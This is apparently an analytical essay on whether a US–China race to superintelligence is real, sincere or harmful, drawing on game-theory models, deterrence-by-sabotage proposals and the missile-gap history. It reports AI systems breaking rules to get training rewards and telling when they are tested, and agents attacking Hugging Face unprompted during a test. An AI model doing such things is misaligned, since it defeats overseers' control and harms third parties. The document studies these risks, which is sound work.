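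The researchers originally worried about misuse by anyone. In 2021 and 2022, Triolo argues, the worry narrowed to China. It then merged with the view, held by Jake Sullivan among others, that the United States should exploit China's dependence on it at certain points in the supply chain. The October 2022 export controls followed. Triolo thinks this shift was misguided, and that its supporters never brought together enough people who understood China, supply chains and the chip industry.

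He puts the cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars. China retaliated with limits on critical minerals, and he thinks the dispute has blocked progress towards international safety rules that China would accept. He is most worried about what happens as companies get close to AGI, when neither government will know exactly how close the other is. In his scenario, either might attack data centres rather than wait to find out, which could start a war over a lead that didn't exist. Beijing might even move against Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips, if it thought American companies were about to use those chips to reach AGI.

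Triolo is less convincing when he is most categorical. He says that all the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the army, and that no military-linked Chinese firm would ever consider using foreign cloud services for sensitive work. The second claim is a prediction about how secretive organisations would behave. His argument about miscalculation doesn't depend on either claim, since governments can misjudge each other whether or not Chinese AI companies work with the army.

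### False, insincere or harmful

Critics of the race story often make three claims together: that it is false, that the people who tell it don't believe it, and that it does harm. Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China*, for example, warns that the "myth" of a race will give large technology companies free rein and leave the world more polluted and less equal. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology entrepreneur who has written with Triolo, calls the story of a winner who rules the world "a false narrative" and immediately blames it for bad policy. These claims are separate, because people can sincerely believe a false story or cynically repeat a true one, and either can do harm.

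To show that China is not racing to build superintelligence, critics need evidence of what Beijing plans, funds and builds. The nationality of the people who say it is racing proves very little, since a claim made mainly by Americans can still be accurate. Talk of a race is also easier to find in the United States, where companies make their case in hearings and advertisements, than in China, which would not publicise a secret programme.

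Talk of AGI isn't purely American either. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build it. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. These are exceptions to "almost entirely", but the ambitions of company executives don't show that the Chinese state is racing.

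Defenders of the race story also point out that rivalry with China is older than the AI companies' campaign. China announced its ambition to lead the world in AI in 2017, and American defence circles reacted at once. Several critics grant the point. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call competition inevitable for now, and Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, says it is real. This is a good answer to the claim that Silicon Valley invented the rivalry, but not to Ó hÉigeartaigh, who objects to the idea that both states are racing to superintelligence and that the winner will dominate for good. That idea became popular in Washington only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

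The charge of insincerity is the hardest to prove. The AI Now Institute says that industry "cynically" promotes the China argument against antitrust laws. Some cases are suspicious. A US intelligence official concluded that OpenAI had used China as a sales pitch in 2017, and Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors two years after he went jogging around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. But Transformer accepts that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, write that at least some of the people who talk this way seem to think a race has begun. Triolo's history also suggests that some advocates are sincere, since some of the people in it were studying the dangers of AI well before the chip controls existed.

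Triolo points to a reversal by Dario Amodei, who warned in 2017 that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but by 2025 was arguing that America must win one. Commercial interest could explain the change, or Amodei may have decided that the race was coming anyway. Someone can consistently think that a race is dangerous and that losing it would be worse.

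Sincere belief in the race could be at least as harmful as insincerity. A company that talks about China only to win contracts may drop the subject when it stops being useful, but an official who believes that the loser will be powerless forever has a reason to keep racing almost regardless of the consequences.

Whether the race framing does harm is a separate question from whether it is accurate, because even an accurate story can make a race worse. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays from a Cambridge University project that comes close to saying this. The contributors argue that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. To show that it has done harm, critics would need more than a timeline of speeches. They would have to show that the framing changed what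 governments did and that the results were worse than they would otherwise have been.

If China were close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate everyone else, a warning could be worth giving even if companies exploited it to escape some sensible regulations. There is much less to justify that harm if China isn't trying to build superintelligence.

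## The view that racing defeats itself

One can think that a race to build superintelligence would leave both the United States and China worse off, even while accepting that they are rivals in AI and that superintelligence would let one dominate the other. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the fullest case for this view in *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke worked at Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, and Futerman at the University of Oxford. The paper was published in December 2024, shortly after the commission advising Congress proposed its programme to acquire AGI.

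### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that anyone who favours racing must make, and try to show that if these assumptions hold, the race would be disastrous. They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

One claim is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, they argue, the technology would have to increase military power suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or attack before it was complete. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a nuclear-armed country could still threaten to retaliate.

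The other assumption is that governments know all this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. Advocates of racing need this assumption because a government that saw no military value in superintelligence would have no reason to race for it.

If the United States starts a project, Chinese leaders who accept both assumptions will conclude that they will be at America's mercy once the project succeeds, and that they must act before then. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but they might launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hackers or conventional missiles, and hope that Washington would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman think this could look better than waiting. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up fighting.

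China might steal the technology instead, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the original Manhattan Project. The United States would then lose its lead and gain little from the project. Securing the project against theft would give rivals more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which a state could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they wouldn't be racing, and there would be no need to beat them.
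- It might hide the project. They think this is unlikely to work, because other governments can watch energy use, supply chains, construction and the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals might hold off because they expected to win. But that would require a very close race, in which nobody had time to spare for safety.

The last point is an objection to Aschenbrenner's hope that the leading country could pause for safety, since a lead long enough for a pause is also long enough to frighten the country behind.

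If the project survived, its owners would still have to control what they had built. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that made it. The sudden leap in capability in the first assumption would make control harder, because methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on much stronger ones, and developers would have little time to invent others. Competition would also tempt them to move people from safety research to making the AI more capable.

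Finally, a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would threaten democracy at home. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country as over China, which would make a coup much easier. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, but an AI would do so only if it had principles that overrode its operators' instructions, and a hurried, secret project is a poor place to work out what those should be. This is a problem for the argument that America should win the race for the sake of democracy.

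Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and an agreement is possible if each side can check on the other. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspectors could not police AI in general, because its military and civilian uses look alike and it will be in use everywhere. But they argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They acknowledge that such a project could become harder to detect if developers learned to train the system across many sites or with much less computing power.

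### Whether the premises hold

The argument works only against people who accept both assumptions. It gives David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who see the race as a competition for markets, no reason to change course. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, but he could question the other assumption, that rivals understand this. In 2024 he thought China had yet to recognize the importance of AGI. Katzke and Futerman reply that an unaware rival is no reason to race, but a government might hurry because it expected its rival to realize this later and hoped to finish first. This plan depends on the rival remaining unaware, yet its supporters keep describing it in public. Chinese and Russian leaders can tell from Amodei's phrase "eternal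 1991", for example, what sort of defeat to expect.

Mateusz, in a post written at Convergence Analysis, doubts the first assumption. Even if some possible AI would give a superpower decisive dominance, he is sceptical that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the cost. Countries often fail to impose their will on much weaker ones, as the United States did in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Even the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have used stone-age technology to drive off visitors from the modern world.

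These examples don't prove much. Mateusz concedes that outsiders have had little to gain from making contact with North Sentinel. America's failed wars show how hard it is to govern a hostile country, but a state that could disable China's nuclear weapons would not have to govern China to dominate it.

If superintelligence would not be decisive, winning the race would be worth less, but the race might be just as dangerous. Mateusz describes a Cold War-like stand-off in which both sides have better weapons and neither has gained anything. Triolo fears that leaders could start a war over a lead that doesn't exist.

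In their October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of a race, Rendall and colleagues list slightly different dangers: the United States might lose the race, the race might cause a war, or the AI might escape human control. They also explain how a war could start without anyone planning a preventive attack. Governments can't count AI the way they count missiles, and tests of what it can do are often wrong, so both sides might expect to win a war. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already crippled its forces. A state falling behind might also let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

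Rendall and colleagues are less certain about preventive war than Katzke and Futerman. Politicians have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless research. Yet the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI had begun an intelligence explosion. If they are right, the danger is small now and would grow very quickly near the end of the race, when leaders would have the least time to think.

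Rendall and colleagues worry mainly about losing control of AI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Current systems already knowingly break rules to get the rewards used in training, and they can often tell when they are being tested. This doesn't show that a superintelligence would turn on people, and Rendall and colleagues don't claim that it does. But a race would leave less time and money for finding out whether it would, and the least careful developer could decide the outcome for everyone.

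### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that China would act before an American project succeeded. But they think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower will attack because the other could destroy it in return.

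Under MAIM, a state that tries to build a superintelligence to dominate the others should expect them to wreck the project. They would start by spying on it, then sabotage it in secret, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI.

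Defending against all this would be hard. Building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that MAIM is already the default and that governments only need to recognise it. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would respond to each kind of threat, build data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They also want inspections, so that states don't bomb data centres that only run chatbots. The stand-off isn't meant to last for decades, but to give states time to develop better ways of checking on each other.

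Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American Manhattan Project because it would provoke an attack. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and no one could verify that others had stopped. They still want the United States to compete by making its own chips and drones.

Wang also paid for the advertisement urging Trump to win "the AI war", and in 2023 he had said that America had to "make sure we move fastest on the technology", a remark Mateusz quotes. Even if he never meant that America should rush to build superintelligence, a Chinese official who saw the advertisement could not have known that, and MAIM depends on each side reading the other's intentions correctly.

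Sabotage may be less stable than nuclear deterrence because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while an attempt to build superintelligence may look like a company training its next model. Before attacking, a government would have to decide which models were too dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a moratorium because nobody could verify it, yet their own scheme requires much of the same information. They answer that spies could provide some of it and that the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections. Still, a mistake under MAIM could mean an attack on a harmless data centre.

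Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, so a victim may not realise that someone has interfered. That makes secret sabotage less likely to start a war, but a government that thinks its engineers made a mistake will try again.

Sabotage also might not work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and cite an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney called *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If hackers failed, a state would have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and accepting defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, but that depends on less drastic methods succeeding.

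Another risk is that a government could mistake an attack its rival never ordered for a deliberate one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to. If such agents had attacked a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might well have taken it for American sabotage and retaliated.

### The industry calls for a slower pace

Also in July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called on governments to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, researchers associated with the American think tank Institute for Progress, examined the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found good evidence of rapid progress towards AI that could do AI research by itself, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI development or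 how dangerous it would be.

Fist and colleagues weren't sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the costs, but they wanted the government to prepare for it. Officials would decide in advance what level of automation was too dangerous. If AI reached that level, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety, or to spreading the AI they already had. Fist and colleagues also recommended extending America's lead over China, which would give it more time to deal with the risks and strengthen its position in negotiations.

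In September, Amodei (2026), the head of one of the leading companies, took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue goals nobody had given it. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

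Amodei saw little point in a pause when people proposed one in 2023. He thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

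- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they could check how it trained its models and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some kinds of coordination might be illegal.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying it.

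Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever others did, but he did not offer to slow down regardless of China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that democracies could slow only as far as their lead allowed. He also renewed his company's call for limits on chip exports and distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express).

The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the essay. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. He has separately named loss of control and concentration of power as the two great risks of AI, and both are on Katzke and Futerman's list.

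Trump said no, arguing that the United States could not afford to lose its lead over China. The Chinese newspaper Global Times attacked the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

The companies could agree more easily than the governments could. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of their competitors, so a slowdown that applied to everyone would have done them little harm, and Amodei wrote that pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some readers saw the essay as marketing. But the evaluators are a real concession, since they could report things the company would rather hide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had begun working with them, and he proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

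Because of his condition about China, Amodei's position still differs considerably from Katzke and Futerman's. He wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. His plan is closer to Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead to work on safety, but Amodei wants to start now.

But if the United States were a year ahead, its companies could delay by only a year in total, rather than a year for each new model. After that they would have to speed up again or persuade China to slow down too. Any lasting slowdown therefore depends on the third step, which requires help from the same government that the rest of the plan is designed to keep behind. The Global Times made this objection in hostile terms, but it is fair. Amodei could reply that Beijing has more reason to bargain with a country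 that is ahead.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy and allies would no longer matter. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, we could not assume that the United States would still control it.

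### Relying on a rival's fear

All these proposals work better if leaders on both sides are afraid of what they might build. An example from Katzke and Futerman shows why fear may not be enough. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards losing control and being dominated by China as equally bad. Building then carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back a 20% risk, so a rational government would build, even though it would be risking human extinction.

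On these figures, the United States would hold back only if it thought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10%. Katzke and Futerman reply that war and the loss of democracy count too. If building also carried, say, a 15% risk of a ruinous war, the total risk would be about 24%, and holding back would be the better choice.

But this only helps if the leaders believe in those risks. A president who puts the chance of losing control at 1% and doesn't expect a war will build unless he is at least 99% sure that China won't. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two governments could trust each other once each had shown that it was reliably rational, but rational people can disagree about how dangerous a technology is. China would also need to know that the American president thought superintelligence was dangerous, and "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he doesn't think so.

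Hendrycks and colleagues hope that governments will be as cautious as the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton would accept a risk of at most three in a million. But other physicists could check the calculation he was judging, and Germany had already been defeated. Nobody can yet calculate the risk from superintelligence, and a government that thinks it is losing a race may not want to hear a high estimate.

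Rendall and colleagues suggest that states share methods for keeping a superintelligence under control, which would require much less trust. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a state that found such a method would have good reason to publish it. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI obey its owners might also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. But the United States could share such research without first finding out whether Chinese leaders were afraid.

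## How talk of a race can start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that a false story of a race could start a real one. Whether this happens depends on what each state thinks its rival will do, how much it would gain by racing alone, and how badly it would fare if left behind. A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how talk can change all three.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them. The other has the same payoffs.

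| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 3 | 1 |

Each state does better by matching its rival, scoring 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, but who will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the others to desert. The trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe has the same structure.

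Let p be the probability this state assigns to its rival racing. Holding back is worth 4 − 4p on average and racing is worth 3 − 2p, so racing is the better choice when p is above 1/2. A state that puts p at 40% will hold back, and one that puts it at 60% will race, even if both want the same things.

The claim "they are already racing" raises p, the probability that a state assigns to its rival racing. Suppose Washington and Beijing both start with p at 40%, so neither races. Then American companies persuade Washington that p is 60%, and it starts to race. Beijing sees the new budgets and data centres, raises its own estimate to 90%, and races too. The companies can now cite China's data centres as proof that they were right. Each state ends up with a payoff of 1, instead of the 4 it would have had if neither had raced.

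The claim that coming second is ruin changes the 0 in the table to −4. Holding back is now worth 4 − 8p, and racing is the better choice once p is above 1/6. A state that believes the claim will race on a suspicion it would otherwise have ignored, even though it has learned nothing new about its rival's plans. The claim also affects the rival, because Beijing can hear what companies tell Washington. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes a loop in which American talk of a winner-take-all contest pushes China to speed up, and China's efforts then seem to justify the talk.

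"The winner takes everything" changes the 3 to 5. Racing is now worth 5 − 4p and holding back 4 − 4p, so racing is better by 1 whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. It is the hardest version to escape, because a state would do better by racing even if it were sure its rival would hold back. In the other two versions, a state with that certainty would prefer to hold back too. An agreement here would therefore need penalties for cheating as well as inspections.

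None of this makes it wrong to warn of a real race. If the rival is racing, a state that learns of it gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Werner accepts that companies might reasonably raise the alarm if Beijing were fully committed and Washington lagged, though in 2024 she thought China was about a year behind.

### Adding a shared disaster

Suppose that only when both states race is there a 20% chance of a disaster, worth −9 to each of them. The average value of both racing then falls from 1 to −1. In a second case, the disaster is just as likely if only one state races, and the state that held back suffers from it too. The next table shows when racing is the better choice in each case.

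| What the states believe | No disaster | Disaster possible if both race | Disaster possible if either races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | p above 50% | never | p above 81% |
| Coming second is ruin | p above 17% | p above 25% | p above 46% |
| The winner takes everything | always | p below 50% | p above 69% |

The risk of disaster makes racing less attractive in every row, so warnings about losing control of AI can counteract talk of a race if both governments believe them. But if one racer is enough to cause the disaster, a state that is sure its rival will race still does better by racing too, because holding back won't protect it and racing might let it win.

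In the last row of the middle column, racing benefits a government only if its rival is likely to give way, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A government in that position has a reason to sound determined to race whatever happens. If both governments do this and neither gives way, they get the worst outcome in the game.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how large the risk of disaster must be before an agreement becomes possible. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes and every state gets 0. A state that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. It therefore prefers to hold back alongside its rival when the chance of losing control is above W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that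 threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race. This matches the first game, where fear of coming second lowers the threshold but never makes racing the best reply to a rival who holds back. The post therefore concludes that the hard part of an agreement is assurance. One reader objected that leaders may not weigh the outcomes as a state would. An ageing leader might hope that superintelligence would let him live for centuries, which would make W very large for him.

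### RAND's model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice in more detail. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

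A country raises its expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B) if it accelerates and its rival doesn't. If that gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the gain is less than c, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Both countries can then stay at the baseline, but they can also get stuck in a race neither wants.

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 25%. Accelerating alone gains a country 2, before subtracting c. If c is 1, both will accelerate. If c is 3, each would prefer that both stay at the baseline, but it will still accelerate if it thinks its rival has more than a one in three chance of doing so. This is because c doesn't grow when the second country accelerates, so once one has accelerated, the other faces the same danger whether or not it joins in.

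In a second version, the countries choose again each round until one of them reaches AGI, and they earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if a country earns more in the meantime by keeping to the baseline than by accelerating alone. For example, if accelerating alone is worth 1 more than restraint when AGI arrives that round and 0.5 less when it doesn't, both countries can hold back as long as the chance of AGI each round is below one in three. So claiming that AGI is imminent can also help start a race, even without mentioning a rival. Restraint can also last if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other cheats, but only if each can detect cheating.

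Abraham and colleagues conclude that governments need ways to verify what their rivals are doing. They also list many limits to their model, which assumes that the two countries are identical, that AGI is certain to arrive, and that both governments agree on the benefits and risks. The last assumption matters most here because it leaves out the kind of disagreement that talk of a race might create.

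*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, reaches a more pessimistic result from different assumptions. It starts with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated but sabotage each other instead. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control. Because repeated play can help keep the peace in the 2025 paper but worsens the rivalry in this one, neither result is a general law about AI.

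### How careful the racers are

In these games, each state chooses whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead assumes that everyone is racing and examines how careful they will be.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, ranging from 0 (nobody minds who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

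Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects are equal when s = μ/(en), so every team chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1.

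Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of a disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ set to 1, which means a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
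|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Talk of ruin for the loser would raise the enmity between teams, e. In the table, halving the enmity between two ignorant teams removes the risk altogether. Extra teams usually increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging projects. But extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own ability and ability counts for much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

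In the model, knowing each other's capability makes a disaster more likely because teams can tell when they need to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.5 takes half of all possible precautions, and one with a lead of 0.1 takes a tenth. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a long lead allows a team to be more cautious. It also suggests that telling the leader a rival is close behind could make it less careful even if the claim is false, though teams in the model know the real gap.

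The two models concern different information, so the finding does not necessarily contradict RAND's call for verification. In the RAND model, states need to know whether a rival is racing, while in the other model, harm comes from teams learning how capable a rival is. But inspectors might well discover both at once. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build trust.

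The model describes teams rather than governments, and it assumes that every team takes part. It can show how a race makes people careless once it is under way, but not whether talk would start one. Abraham and colleagues likewise object that it leaves out why the players invest in AI.

### Why the fear is hard to dispel

Even if talk can raise p, a government may not be able to lower it again by explaining that it isn't racing, because of the security dilemma. Abraham and colleagues, citing a 1978 article on the dilemma by the political scientist Robert Jervis, note that it is especially likely when states can't tell each other's offensive capabilities from defensive ones. Each side is then unsure what the other can do and what it intends, and builds up its forces for fear of being exploited.

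AI fits this description well because its military and civilian uses look very similar. Commercial investment can therefore look like a race to a government that already expects one, and a speech about winning can wrongly convince that government that a race is under way.

Some people also have reasons to encourage this fear. Citing the political scientist Jack Snyder, Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which interest groups exaggerated foreign threats. These groups had privileged access to information and a narrow interest in competitive policies. A company that wins contracts when its country races may profit even if the country's payoff falls from 4 to 1, as in the first game, because the whole country shares the loss.

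Such groups are hard for officials to ignore because they know things that others don't. An AI company understands its own models better than the government does and probably has a fair idea of what Chinese labs can do. It may exaggerate, but it may also be the first to notice a real threat. The missile gap was a dispute over whether such a threat existed, and in that case the true numbers later became known.

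### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and a few weeks later the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to a CIA history (1975), American intelligence agencies quickly wrote a new estimate describing the Soviet missile programme as an extremely high priority and perhaps a crash effort. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in missiles.

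U.S. agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that in late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 ICBMs by 1960, and the Air Force expected 500. By early 1960 the CIA had cut its forecast for the end of that year to 36, but the Air Force's estimate remained higher throughout. In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 by 1963, against 130 for the United States, according to the volunteer-edited Military Wiki.

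At the end of 1960 the Soviet Union had two ICBMs. The United States had been ahead all along. Its first ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one.

The scare helped John F. Kennedy, who had been talking about a missile gap since 1958 and narrowly won the presidency in 1960. It also helped the Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs and had the highest estimate of the threat. According to Military Wiki, Robert McNamara, later Kennedy's defence secretary, said that Senator Stuart Symington leaked the Air Force's figures to Kennedy. This fits the pattern of a group with inside information and a stake in the answer.

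But the Air Force didn't invent the threat. The CIA talking paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says the estimates of 1957 to 1960 "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it". It mainly blames the surge in Soviet missile tests and space flights from the summer of 1957, which impressed analysts, politicians and the public. The agency was defending its own record, but the tests were real, and the Soviet Union did all it could to hide how few missiles followed them. Still, British intelligence estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately from much the same raw evidence, so American assumptions must have mattered too.

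It isn't clear whether Kennedy knew better. He received an intelligence briefing during the campaign, and Day suggests in *Of myths and missiles* that a historian could compare Kennedy's speeches before and after it. But even a full briefing could not have settled whether Siberia was full of missiles. The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960 and narrowed the uncertainty, but only a mission in late 1961 proved that it was not.

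By then the scare had already had some effect. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), it helped set patterns in the arms race that outlasted the Cold War. The United States built about a thousand ICBMs during the 1960s, although it now knew that it was ahead. The Soviet Union sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, then built ICBMs so quickly that by about 1970 it had more of them than the United States, as Americans had feared in 1957.

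The first game would predict that sequence, but this doesn't prove that the scare caused the Soviet build-up. Soviet leaders had wanted ICBMs before any American spoke of a gap, and they had other reasons to want more after they had to withdraw their missiles from Cuba. They were also responding to American missiles, which might have been almost as numerous if Kennedy had never mentioned a gap.

The comparison with AI is weaker still, because only governments buy missiles, whereas American companies build data centres to compete with one another and would probably build many of them even if nobody mentioned China. Satellites could count missile sites, but they can't show how close a laboratory is to superintelligence, so a false alarm about AI might last longer than four years. Someone arguing for the opposite lesson could cite the 1930s, when Britain was slow to act on warnings about German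 rearmament.

The games have a similar weakness, since their results depend largely on the payoffs the modeler chooses. They show that talk could start a race between two governments that would both rather avoid one. For that to happen with AI, Chinese leaders would have to believe what American executives say about superintelligence, and they might dismiss it as salesmanship. They may also learn more from American chip controls and spending, which they can observe directly, than from speeches.

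## Whether industry talk moved Washington

An American official can agree with an AI company about China without having got the idea from the company. Showing that the company's talk changed a policy requires knowing who said what to whom, what the government then decided, and whether it would have decided the same thing anyway. Evidence of influence is strong if it ties particular people or arguments to a decision that other causes explain poorly. It is suggestive if the relevant people had access to officials around the time of the decision, but other causes explain the decision nearly as well. It is weak if no decision followed, or if the decision came before the talk.

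### Altman's 2017 pitch

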